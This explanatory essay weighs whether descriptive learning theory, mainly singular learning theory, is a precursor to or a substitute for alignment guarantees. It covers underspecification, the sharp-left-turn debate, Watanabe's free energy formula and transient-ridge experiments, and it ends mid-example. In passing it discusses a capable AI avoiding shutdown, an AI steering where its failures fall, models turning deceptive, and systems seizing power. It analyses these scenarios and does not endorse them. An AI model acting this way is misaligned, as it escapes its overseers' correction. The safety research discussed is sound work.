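# Descriptive learning theory as a stepping stone to alignment guarantees, or a substitute for them

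## Guarantees, descriptions of training, and the dispute between them

Descriptive learning theory studies what neural networks usually learn under ordinary training. It aims to explain and predict what they learn, without proving that nothing can go wrong. Since about 2023, some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to try to do what people want, have pursued it in two main forms: singular learning theory, from Bayesian statistics, and computational mechanics, from physics. Other alignment researchers want guarantees, which are proofs that a system or training method is safe under stated assumptions. Alignment researchers disagree, even among those doing the descriptive work, about whether that work leads to guarantees, substitutes for them, or does neither.

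### A model that passes every test

A neural network is a long formula full of adjustable numbers, its weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, divide training into four components, all of them open to inspection. The architecture is the shape of the formula. The data are examples, often inputs paired with the right outputs. The loss is a single number for how badly the network does on those examples, and the learning rule is a recipe for lowering it. The simplest version of the rule is

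θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

where θ(t) is the full list of weights after t steps, L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size, or learning rate. So the computer starts from random weights, works out which small change would lower the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats, for large models over millions of steps. This is gradient descent. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network is to follow. Whatever rule it ends up with is a by-product of pushing the loss down.

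A toy experiment shows why that matters. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) to answer yes or no to strings of at most 40 brackets. Half of the million training strings were properly nested, like "(())", and the right answer was yes. The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the right answer was no. Two rules fit such data perfectly. A network can count the brackets and answer yes whenever the two totals match, or it can check nesting and answer yes only if, reading from the left, the closing brackets also never outnumber the opening ones. The rules disagree about strings like ")(", where the totals match but the order is wrong, and the researchers excluded all such strings from the training data.

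All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh strings of the familiar kind. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings of the withheld kind. One cluster of models output yes for nearly all of them, as counting would, and another mostly output no, as nesting would. In a small third cluster, the output depended only on the first symbol, with yes for "(" and no for ")". That rule gets half of the "no" strings in the training data wrong, so these models can't have been using it there. Li and colleagues guess that the rule was left over from early in training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

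If a bracket checker has passed every test its owner can think of, but all the tests used strings like the training data, the scores can't show whether it will accept ")(". Counting brackets and checking their nesting earn the same score on those tests, but only a checker that counts would accept this string. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about large models, calling the problem underspecification. Many settings of the weights reach equally low loss while computing their answers in different ways, and they can behave differently when the inputs change. The paper concludes that standard testing is not enough to assure anyone that a widely deployed, generally intelligent system is safe.

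A model's generalisation is how it behaves on inputs it was not trained on. The training data do not fully determine this behaviour, so it also depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, traces this bias to the learning rule, the architecture, the order of the data and several other choices, and treats it as what governs behaviour outside the training data.

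The bracket experiment shows the bias. Models with a single layer never learned nesting. Models with two or three layers learned either nesting or counting, depending on their settings and on the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of a run. Weight decay, a standard method for keeping weights small, moved two-layer models towards nesting but one-layer and three-layer models towards counting. This last result makes it hard to say that training just finds the simplest rule, because which rule is simplest seems to depend on the network.

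### What a guarantee covers

The owner of the checker could try to prove a worst-case guarantee, which covers every input or situation in a stated class, including rare ones and ones an adversary has chosen. For strings of between one and 40 brackets, the owner could do this by brute force. There are 2⁴¹ − 2 such strings, about 2.2 trillion, and with enough time and computers the owner could run the checker on all of them and compare each answer with the nesting rule. If every answer matched, the checker could not fail on any string in the class, whoever supplied it. The guarantee would not cover longer strings.

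The example is easier than a language model in two ways. Its class of inputs is small, whereas the number of possible 1,000-token prompts (tokens are words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 4,700 digits. "Correctly nested" also has a one-line definition, and there is no accepted one-line definition of "safe".

Proofs of this type exist for image classifiers, within narrow limits. Certified local robustness is a proof that no alteration below a set size can change the network's answer for a particular image. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tests whether "lucky" random seeds, those that produce models with unusually high certified robustness on one set of test images, keep their advantage on a second set. They did for handwritten digits, with a correlation of at least 96.6% at every alteration size tested. For models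 trained on another dataset, Mars Frost, the correlation was weak. Each certificate still holds for the image it covers, but the inference from those images to new ones fails, because it is an ordinary statistical inference with no proof behind it.

Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University who advises UK AISI's Alignment Project, argues that provable guarantees suit settings where a solution has to hold up under optimisation pressure, meaning that something is searching for its weak spots. For example, a checker that fails on one string in a billion is fine if strings arrive at random, but useless if the sender has found the string it fails on.

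An asymptotic guarantee is weaker. Resolution, an alignment nonprofit launched in 2026, uses the term for an assurance that a training procedure converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Such results exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms, in which a system learns from rewards, but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove the guarantee from assumptions about training, rather than prove it for neural networks, and then bring practice as close to those assumptions as it can.

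UK AISI's Alignment Team acknowledges in its 2025 research agenda that guarantees from learning theory would still allow some failures. These guarantees usually promise success in a fraction 1 − ε of cases, where ε is a small error rate. If ε is 0.001, a bracket checker given a million strings may get about a thousand of them wrong. The standard theory treats those errors as scattered at random over the data. The team points out that in the worst case for safety, an advanced AI system could control where its failures fall.

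A bracket checker has no strategy, but it can illustrate a milder version of the problem. Suppose a theorem guarantees a low error rate on strings drawn the same way as the training strings. A checker that only counts brackets could make no errors on those strings and still get every string like ")(" wrong, because the training procedure never draws one. The theorem would be true, but the owner would learn nothing from it about their original question.

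### What a description covers

A descriptive theory would instead give the owner a well-founded expectation about which rule training probably produced. The bracket results already support a crude expectation of this kind. If the checker has one layer and its makers used weight decay, it almost certainly counts brackets, because every such model in the experiment did (60 of them, going by the study's design). In some deeper models, the researchers found attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the string, that tracked where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Models with such heads on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. But when the researchers disabled heads of this kind, some turned out to have been working against the nesting rule, so the pattern was a good sign of the rule without being its mechanism.

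A theory would have to explain these regularities and predict new ones. Simon and colleagues think such a theory of deep learning is emerging. They expect it to describe coarse, aggregate quantities and to prioritize accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. Their history of the field explains why. Classical learning theory provided end-to-end guarantees for simple models. Neural networks then performed better than those theorems could guarantee or explain, and many theorists turned from proving what is possible to measuring how networks behave.

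One success of descriptive learning theory is a method for choosing learning rates. Engineers must choose a learning rate for each model, and under the usual conventions the best value shifts as networks get wider. An analysis of infinitely wide networks yielded a way of scaling the settings that keeps the best value nearly constant, so engineers can tune a small, cheap model and use the result on a large one. The method works in practice at widths where the mathematics doesn't strictly apply, and the theory doesn't fully explain why. This is useful knowledge about training, but it is very different from a proof that some outcome cannot occur.

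A single counterexample within its stated class disproves a worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't necessarily disprove a descriptive theory. If the 61st one-layer checker with weight decay happened to nest, a descriptive theory might still hold, though the result would be puzzling.

### How the two theories reached alignment research

Before either theory arrived, mathematical alignment research was mostly agent foundations, which seeks mathematical theories of agents in general, whatever they are built from. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the work as reading mathematics, thinking, and trying to formulate and prove theorems, with no experiments. The powerful agents it studies don't exist yet, and Altair holds that current AI models don't display the phenomenon. The precedent is Alan Turing's theory of computation, which came before the machines it described. A long reply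 to the essay objects that if a theory doesn't apply to humans or current AI systems, there is no way to find out that it is wrong. Agent foundations offers little to the owner of the bracket checker, and was never meant to, because it studies what a capable agent would do rather than the quirks of one training run.

Singular learning theory (SLT) starts much closer to the network. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it over about two decades as a theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Neural networks are such models, and they break the assumptions behind much of textbook statistics. SLT's free energy formula describes how learning trades a solution's accuracy against its complexity, so the theory bears directly on inductive bias.

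Watanabe's theory came into alignment research through Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, who had taken it up out of curiosity about deep learning. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview for the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he recalls that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, later a researcher at Timaeus, wrote to ask how the theory could contribute to alignment. Murfet didn't answer the first email, but Gietelink Oldenziel kept writing, and Murfet eventually replied that he thought the theory had no use there. The alignment writing he found easiest to follow was on agent foundations, which seemed far from statistics. He changed his mind as he read more about the alignment problem and came to believe that AI would keep improving with scale. By mid-2023 he had sketched a programme for studying how structure forms in a network during training,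 by analogy with developmental biology. He and others turned it into developmental interpretability.

A summit on SLT and alignment followed from 19 June to 1 July 2023. Announcing it in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) wrote that understanding the knowledge and computation inside AI systems "will not solve AI alignment on its own", but that significant progress would likely involve breakthroughs in that understanding. That October, van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) introduced Timaeus, a research organisation devoted to the programme, in *Announcing Timaeus*. Murfet left academia in early 2025 to direct its research, according to his MATS mentor profile, *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*. Timaeus's researchers have since joined Resolution.

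Gietelink Oldenziel also brought in computational mechanics, a theory from physics of what an optimal predictor must keep track of about the past. Paul Riechers had done a doctorate in it under Jim Crutchfield, its leading figure, and regarded neural networks as unprincipled. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who trained rats, had urged the theory on his lab mates for years without finding a use for it. In AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024), both say they were sceptical when Gietelink Oldenziel proposed applying it to neural networks, because the theory concerns processes that unfold in time, while a transformer passes information forward through its layers with no loop. Riechers changed his mind when he saw that the model's internal state does go through such a process as it reads through a text.

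Riechers and Shai founded Simplex in 2024. It has since received a grant from Astera, which published an interview with the two founders in *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025). Simplex's best-known finding is that small transformers represent, in geometric form, a running estimate of the hidden state of whatever produced their data. For safety, Shai hopes that a theory linking a network's internal structure to everything it can do would also cover its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. He adds that extending the current work to the largest models would take an enormous amount of effort.

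### Three positions

Views on what all this is for fall roughly into three.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue explicitly that descriptive theory is a necessary precursor to well-founded assurance about AI systems, whether by proof or otherwise. They hold that such assurance requires first understanding how training data shape what a network learns and how it generalises.

Another view treats descriptive theory as a pragmatic replacement for guarantees. On this view, guarantees for real neural networks will not arrive in time, or at all, so people should use predictive theory directly to notice when training is heading towards a bad outcome and redirect it. UK AISI's learning-theory agenda describes one such use, forecasting when a model is likely to become deceptive and intervening before it does, though the institute also wants guarantees.

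The third view is that the work is a distraction and perhaps harmful, since a better theory of deep learning may do more to make AI powerful than to make it safe. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a version of this worry with Murfet, that perhaps people trying to prevent a catastrophe should not work on the subject.

One person can hold more than one of these views. Murfet thinks alignment may be "theoretically blocked", which is close to the precursor view. Yet he told Filan that if AI progress stalled and theory looked likely to restart it, he and his colleagues would have to reconsider their research. Resolution's plan draws on both of the hopeful views. The plan is to improve training in the near term through a better understanding of deep learning, and to develop asymptotic guarantees later. Someone could also consistently believe that a science of training must come before any guarantee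 and that publishing it now would be a mistake.

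## The argument that a science of training has to come first

Much of the case for putting a science of training first builds on a warning from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the main centre of agent foundations research. His *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) predicts that some AI system will eventually become very capable in fields far outside its training, and that its good behaviour won't carry over with its abilities. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and compares it to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and humans evolved appetites for food and sex as a result. Once people could reason well about anything, they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

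Soares expects this because almost any demanding training teaches a system to think accurately, but nothing comparable moves its goals towards the ones its trainers intended. A capable system with other goals has a reason to avoid being shut down, so its abilities undermine whatever its trainers taught it about accepting shutdown.

On AXRP, Murfet restates the warning as a problem in statistics, with no need for evolution or for a system that resists its training. Combined with the conclusion that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw from similar reasoning, his version comes to five premises:

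1. People align AI systems mainly by choosing the data to train them on.
2. Some patterns in data are deeper than others, in that they account for more of the data, and training writes deep patterns into a network more firmly.
3. The patterns behind capabilities such as reasoning and planning are deep, and the ones that alignment training adds are shallow.
4. When the data change a lot, as they may between training and deployment, a network keeps its deep structures and loses shallow ones.
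5. Without a theory of how patterns in data become structures in a network, nobody can tell which structures will last, or make good behaviour one of them.

Arithmetic is the standard example of a deep pattern. A model that sees enough scenes of the world will encounter the rules of counting everywhere. The training added later to make it behave well is a much smaller share of what it sees. If all five premises hold, good behaviour will probably fail before abilities do, and nobody can have well-founded confidence in an advanced AI system until the theory exists.

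### What the data decide

Most current alignment methods shape a model through its training data. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus makes this point in a talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), by comparing pairs of methods. Developers can train a model to reason by rewarding it according to an automatic checker of mathematics and code. They can train a chatbot to be helpful and harmless by rewarding it according to human preferences, a standard method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The two methods use much the same learning technique but different data.

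Hoogland goes further and argues that data matter more than a network's architecture, because different architectures trained on the same data often develop very similar internal representations. The bracket checkers of Li and colleagues are a small counterexample, since they learned different rules from the same kind of data. The owner could not have used a theory that covered only the data to work out which rule a given checker had learned.

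### Strong patterns and weak ones

There is good evidence that networks learn strong patterns first, and the clearest comes from deep linear networks, which are stacks of layers that only multiply and add. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the stack learns differently. Theorists can split the statistical relation between its inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, citing work by Andrew Saxe and others, report that deep linear networks learn the patterns with larger singular values earlier and more robustly.

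One pattern and two layers are enough to see why it comes earlier. Let s be the strength of the pattern in the data. Give the network one weight per layer, w₁ and w₂, so that the product a = w₁w₂ measures how much of the pattern it has learned, and let the loss be ½(s − a)². If the two weights start small and equal, gradient descent with very small steps gives

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

While a is tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate of about 2s. Starting from a = 0.001, a pattern of strength s = 10 reaches half its full value at t ≈ 0.46, while a pattern of strength s = 1 takes until t ≈ 3.45.

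Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite similar results for infinitely wide networks. They add that small language models first learn pairs of adjacent words, then longer phrases, and only later structures such as nested brackets.

But Murfet's argument also depends on networks keeping strong patterns for longer when the data change, and learning a pattern early doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the toy network has fully learned both patterns, and then the data change so that the same inputs keep arriving but neither pattern holds any more. The equation becomes da/dt = −2a². After one unit of time, the strong pattern has fallen from 10 to about 0.48, which is 5% of what it was, while the weak one has fallen from 1 to 0.33. The strong pattern is still the larger of the two, but it has lost a much bigger share. (If the inputs that carry the patterns stop arriving instead, a stays the same for each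 pattern, and the network keeps both.) Real networks may well behave differently, but it seems that how long a pattern lasts depends on how the data change as well as on how strong the pattern was.

Murfet treats the link between depth and durability as an open question, though he thinks the results on linear networks offer some support for it. To answer the question with SLT, researchers would need to measure how well each structure inside a network withstands changes in the data. He told AXRP that he and his colleagues had ideas for doing this but that the work was at a very early stage. He called his account of how SLT would eventually help with the sharp left turn "a motivating story" without a lot of support yet.

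### Whether alignment would break first

The main evidence that alignment is shallow comes from experiments in which researchers retrained models that had been through safety training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite two such studies and conclude that current safety training creates structures that further training can easily disrupt.

I'd be wrong to stretch this evidence very far.

 

The people in these studies set out to remove the safety training, whereas Murfet worries about changes that aren't meant to affect it. The claim is also comparative, so supporting it would require showing that the same change in data degrades good behaviour more than, say, arithmetic. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that researchers know little about how robust different kinds of structure are to different kinds of change.

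Some researchers think the comparison goes the other way. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, presents their case, drawing mainly on Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope. People usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still oppose making one. So a model that has learned human preferences could apply them to things that neither it nor anyone else can do yet. Human preferences also appear throughout the text that language models learn from, which suggests that these preferences are a deep pattern by Murfet's own standard.

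A model can know what people want without acting on it. The review's author ends up mostly pessimistic for a related reason. When people check each step, they can tell the system what they think of every new option. A system that makes discoveries on its own keeps changing the situations it faces, and its motivation to be helpful has to persist through those changes.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the leap in human capabilities is a bad guide to AI training because it happened for reasons specific to evolution. Each generation of animals learns a great deal, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die. This objection is a problem for Soares's argument, but not for Murfet's version, which doesn't rely on evolution.

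*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, agrees with Soares's conclusion but gives reasons that have little to do with depth. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers to logarithm problems start with a 2. When it uses the rule to model a bridge, its calculations will be inconsistent, and a capable model will find the mistake and stop relying on the rule. But if it has learned a mixture of being nice and making people dependent on it, nothing in the world will show it that making people dependent is an error. The essay also argues that a model with exactly the values its trainers intended probably wouldn't score best in training, because graders reward traits such as agreeableness over sincerity.

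That last point complicates the argument that a science of training has to come first. If it is right, trainers may be training the wrong pattern into the model, and knowing how to train patterns in more deeply would make things worse. A science of training would help only if it could also predict which values score best in a messy training environment.

### Neural networks or agents in general

If ordinary trial and error isn't enough, alignment needs a theory, which might or might not be a theory of neural networks. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, a forum post from 2023, argues for a theory of neural networks. Its author thinks a sharp left turn is fairly unlikely, but that research should prepare for one because catastrophe is much more likely if trial and error fails.

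According to the post, the more researchers assume about future AI systems, the more they can prove or measure now, but the more likely it is that an assumption turns out false. Assuming that future systems will be like the language models of 2023 is too much. Researchers in agent foundations assume only that future systems will be agents of some kind, and the author thinks this is why the field has made so little progress. Assuming that they will be neural networks is a middle option. It also lets researchers study inductive bias, which matters only if people build AI systems by training them.

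One of the post's examples is a hypothesis that networks learn skills in discrete units, the most useful first. If a small set of units were enough for general intelligence, a network would learn those units early, so a sudden leap late in training would be unlikely. Confirming the hypothesis would weaken the case for expecting a sharp left turn. The author describes such findings as plausible hypotheses that other researchers dispute.

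One commenter replies that nobody, including Soares, has stated the sharp left turn clearly, so research aimed at it might not address it. Another guesses that the agent-foundations answer is that human values have to survive two transitions. In the first, a trained network becomes the most intelligent agent in existence, and in the second, that network writes a successor that may work in a completely different way. On this view, a theory of gradient descent would cover only the first transition.

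In *Agent foundations*, Altair gives a similar reason for studying agents in general, which is that agency doesn't depend on what an agent is built from. He says in the comments that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but that after more than three years he doesn't have one yet. The science of deep learning already has findings, but they may not apply to the successor, which agent foundations would cover if it worked.

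A defender of the science of deep learning could answer that an aligned network would work out how to align its successor. According to *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, every AI company's alignment plan depends on AI doing this kind of work. The essay objects that nobody knows how hard the task is, nobody has tried the methods before, and a failure would kill everyone.

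A science of deep learning may also be less tractable than the 2023 post assumes. *Science of Deep Learning*, an earlier agenda, argues that progress on alignment requires understanding networks and their training in much more detail. One commenter calls this among the least impactful things an alignment researcher could do, since several academic fields have tried to explain why deep learning succeeds without settling the question. Another disagrees, arguing that training works so well that few people bother to understand the models it produces.

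Murfet's position is closer to agent foundations than the 2023 post is. In a forum comment, he says the aspects of intelligence that matter for alignment may be universal, meaning that they arise for fundamental reasons in many kinds of sufficiently intelligent systems. If they are, people can study them now and reasonably expect them to persist as systems grow. If they aren't, he writes, "we have to get lucky", and stay lucky. He regards SLT as a theory of universal aspects of learning, though not yet a theory of deep learning.

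This leaves out a middle case, in which some features of networks might change with scale, but slowly enough for developers to measure them again in each new model. Remeasuring would take work but wouldn't depend on luck. It would fail if one model were drastically different from the last, which is what Soares predicts. The bracket checkers also show that even tiny networks trained on the same task can respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. Larger networks may behave more alike, but researchers would need to show this for the behaviour that matters to safety.

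### What made steam boilers safe

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the steam engine to answer the objection that alignment may not need much theory, since machine learning has come a long way with almost none. Tinkerers developed the engine, they write, but as engines ran at higher pressures and temperatures, people died in accidents, and a deeper understanding of thermodynamics "became necessary to ensure safety".

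In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and, by Hoogland's count, killed ten people. The House of Commons set up a select committee, which recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests before use. Hoogland compares these respectively to interpretable designs, guardrails, and tests for dangerous capabilities. He adds that the committee also wanted long-term research, and that thermodynamics followed some decades later.

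The history of boilers is weak evidence that a science is necessary. All three remedies came from practical experience, before the theory. Sadi Carnot's founding work on heat engines appeared in 1824 and dealt with how much work an engine can get from heat. Whether a boiler bursts depends on the strength and condition of its metal as well as on the pressure inside. The United States Steamboat Act of 1852 relied on federal inspectors, who tested boilers under water pressure while physicists were still working out the second law of thermodynamics. People made boilers much less dangerous with better materials, testing and rules, without waiting for a theory of heat, though science surely helped later engineers build safer ones. Murfet uses thermodynamics mainly as an example of theory making a technology more powerful.

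Other alignment researchers use the steam engine to stand for the easy case. The essay on AI alignment and the steam engine quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, as saying that if alignment only requires training away easily detectable problems, "we are very much in the trivial/steam engine world".

The comparison with steam engines is also worrying, because nobody knows how to test an AI system more capable than its testers as safely as an inspector can test a boiler. The inspector can fill the boiler with cold water and raise the pressure well past its working level, and if it splits, little harm follows. The essay also describes Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam vehicle of 1769, which had no brakes because no earlier steam machine had needed them, and which allegedly hit a wall. Later engineers could learn from that mistake, but we might not get the chance to learn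 from a similar one with a superintelligent system.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also point to nuclear reactors, which nobody could run safely without deep theory. But nobody could have built a reactor without that theory either. Neural networks already work without such a theory, so the steam engine is a closer comparison, and it gives weaker support to the argument that theory has to come first.

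### Helpful or necessary

It is much easier to show that a science of training would help than to show that it is necessary. If strong patterns really do outlast weak ones, developers would want to know which patterns are strong. But the theory is necessary only if every other way of gaining the same confidence fails, and at least one still works to some extent. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing it directly, though it treats making models behave well for the right reasons as a separate and harder problem.

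How much theory alignment needs also depends on how much confidence people demand. Soares, whose warning started the argument, calls the pursuit of provable safety guarantees "silly". He would call an AI system safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Developers might meet that standard with methods they only partly understand. A guarantee, however, needs well-supported assumptions about training, and those seem harder to get without a science of training.

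Researchers could train many models that all pass the same tests, use theory to predict which ones will misbehave after a large change in the data, and then make the change. If the predictions beat the best testing methods that use similar resources, and kept doing so as models grew, that would show the theory is useful for safety work. To show that the theory is necessary, researchers would also need a reason why no test could do as well. There is no such reason for the bracket checker, because its owner can type in ")(". There is one for an AI system that would misbehave only if it had a real chance to seize power, because nobody can safely give it that chance. Confidence about such a system has to come from something other than testing, and a science of training is one candidate.

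## What singular learning theory predicts about training, and what it leaves open

Singular learning theory gives a precise account of which solutions a learner comes to favour, but it describes a learner that uses Bayes' rule rather than gradient descent. Such a learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the weights and never commits to one. The initial distribution is called the prior. Each sample shifts probability towards the settings that predicted it well, and the updated distribution is called the posterior. Watanabe's theorems concern how much of the posterior lies in each region of weight space.

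### The free energy of a region

Suppose the learner has seen n samples. The loss on one sample is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and L(w) is the average loss at weights w. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of w is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL(w)). Adding this up over a whole region gives

Z = ∫ φ(w) e^(−nL(w)) dw

where φ is the prior density. The region's free energy, a term from physics, is F = −log Z. The lower a region's free energy, the more of the posterior it holds.

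An informal argument turns this integral into something much simpler. Let L, without the w, be the lowest loss in the region. Weights whose loss is higher than that by ε count for less by a factor of e^(−nε), so they hardly matter once ε is much bigger than 1/n. That makes Z roughly e^(−nL) times the volume of weights whose loss is within 1/n of the best. For small ε, the volume of weights within ε of the best loss is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor, where λ is a positive number called the learning coefficient. Setting ε = 1/n makes the volume proportional to n^(−λ), and taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

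F ≈ nL + λ log n

The term nL penalizes inaccuracy. It is the total loss over all the samples, so it grows in proportion to their number. The term λ log n penalizes complexity and grows far more slowly. The formula leaves out constants, including the effect of the prior, and terms that grow more slowly than log n.

### What the learning coefficient measures

Halving the tolerance ε shrinks the volume of acceptable weights by a factor of 2^λ, which is 32 for λ = 5 and about a million for λ = 20. So λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify acceptable weights each time the tolerance halves.

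A model with two weights, x and y, shows how λ can vary. If the loss is x² + y², the acceptable settings form a disc of area πε, and λ is 1. If the loss is x² and y does nothing, they form a strip of width 2√ε, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is x⁴, the strip widens to 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4.

In textbook statistical models, where each setting of the weights gives a different distribution, λ is always half the number of weights, as with the disc. In a neural network, many settings give the same behaviour, which makes the network singular and allows λ to be much lower. Researchers therefore often call λ an effective parameter count. It generally varies across settings of the weights, and its value near a particular setting is called the local learning coefficient, or LLC.

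### When one region overtakes another

Suppose region A contains a simple solution with L = 0.10 and λ = 5, and region B contains a more accurate but more complex one with L = 0.09 and λ = 20.

| Samples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 228.2 |
| 10,000 | 1,046.1 | 1,084.2 |
| 14,400 | 1,487.9 | 1,487.5 |
| 20,000 | 2,049.5 | 1,998.1 |
| 100,000 | 10,057.6 | 9,230.3 |

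B becomes more probable than A when 0.01n exceeds 15 log n, which happens at about 14,400 samples. Before that, B's greater accuracy doesn't make up for its complexity. The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 14,000 samples, A is about 25 times as probable as B, and at 15,000, B is about 300 times as probable as A. Sudden changes like this are the theoretical reason for expecting training to go through distinct stages.

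If two solutions have the same loss, only the complexity term separates them. *Patterning* (2026) calls this case internal model selection, in which the posterior favours the solution with the lower λ. The odds in its favour grow as n raised to the difference between the two λ values.

The calculation shows which region is more probable, but not which is safer. The free energies would be the same whether A was a rule the developers wanted and B a set of memorised answers, or A was a crude shortcut and B the rule they wanted.

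### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large transformer, so researchers estimate it. They start at the trained weights, w*, and let the weights wander at random nearby, with one force pulling them towards low loss and another tethering them to w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at w*)

where nβ sets how strongly low loss pulls. This works because, where volume grows as ε^λ, the average excess loss under such a pull is λ/(nβ). If nβ is 30 and the loss rises by 0.5 on average, the estimate is 15.

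The procedure treats the network as if it were a Bayesian learner confined to the area around w*. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls this the network's local Bayesian model. Researchers can apply the procedure to a network trained by any method, but it doesn't explain how training reached w*.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tests the estimates without knowing the true values. If λ is low, the weights don't need to be precise, so rounding them should do little harm. For Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, saved at many points in training, the researchers found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding. Over much of training, the relationship was close to a straight line, with an R² (the share of variation the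 line accounts for) of at least 0.98.

This is good evidence that the estimates track something real in large models, but not that they are accurate, since the line would be just as straight if every estimate were half the true value. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true coefficients.

### A general solution that gives way to memorisation

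Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, looked for the trade-off between loss and complexity in real training runs. Each input to their transformers was a sequence of 16 examples, each with eight random numbers and a label. The label was a weighted sum of those numbers plus some noise. The eight weights, which the researchers call the task, stayed the same throughout a sequence but were hidden from the model. It had to predict each label from the examples before it.

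The researchers varied the number of tasks in the training data from 1 to 32,768, and also trained a model that got a new task with every sequence. A model can make good predictions in two ways. It can use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the task from the examples alone and works equally well on tasks that were not in the training data. Or it can memorise the training tasks and work out which of them best fits the examples so far. Memorising is more accurate on the training tasks, especially early in a sequence when there are few examples, but less accurate on new tasks.

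The main models all had two layers and 2.65 million parameters, started from the same random weights, and trained for 150,000 steps with 1,024 sequences per step. Carroll and colleagues then compared the models' predictions with those of the two ideal methods and measured the models' error on new tasks.

Models trained on up to 128 tasks ended up close to the memorising method, those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended up somewhere in between. But in the models with 16 to 128 tasks, error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as they began to memorise. Carroll and colleagues call this "transient ridge". The error was lowest at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks, step 9,200 with 64 and step 14,700 with 128, so the model with 128 tasks did best on new tasks less than a tenth of the way through training.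 Someone watching only its loss on the training tasks would have had no reason to stop there, because memorising lowers that loss.

The free energy formula offers an explanation. When there are very few tasks, memorising them is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so training should go straight to memorising. As tasks are added, memorising requires more complexity and its accuracy advantage shrinks. Like region B in the example above, it then has the lower free energy only after a lot of data. With enough tasks, training should end before the switch to memorising happens.

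The measurements mostly fit. As the number of tasks grew, the gap in loss between the two ideal methods shrank and the estimated λ of the memorising models rose, passing that of the ridge-like models at around the number of tasks where the detour first appeared. The success is qualitative, because Carroll and colleagues did not predict that the turn would come at step 14,700, and nobody has a rule for converting training steps into the n of the formula.

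Some results fit the theory only loosely or not at all. The estimated λ of the memorising models stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, which surprised the researchers and may mean that those models only partly memorised. The formula also implies that the more accurate solution is always favoured eventually, yet models trained on many tasks never moved away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues consider whether these models were too small to memorise so many tasks, needed more training, or had lost the ability to change. They also consider whether gradient descent departs from the Bayesian pattern here, but reach no firm conclusion. The main results also come from a single random seed.

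Other networks move from a more complex solution to a simpler one. In "grokking", a network first memorises its training examples and only later finds a general solution with about the same loss. Carroll and colleagues point out that their trade-off doesn't explain a change that lowers complexity, although the terms the formula leaves out might. So knowing only that a network has just gone through a transition isn't enough to tell whether its solution has become more or less general.

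### Simple for whom?

Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher who has also worked on generalisation, argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that a low λ needn't go with a function that people would call simple. His example is a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

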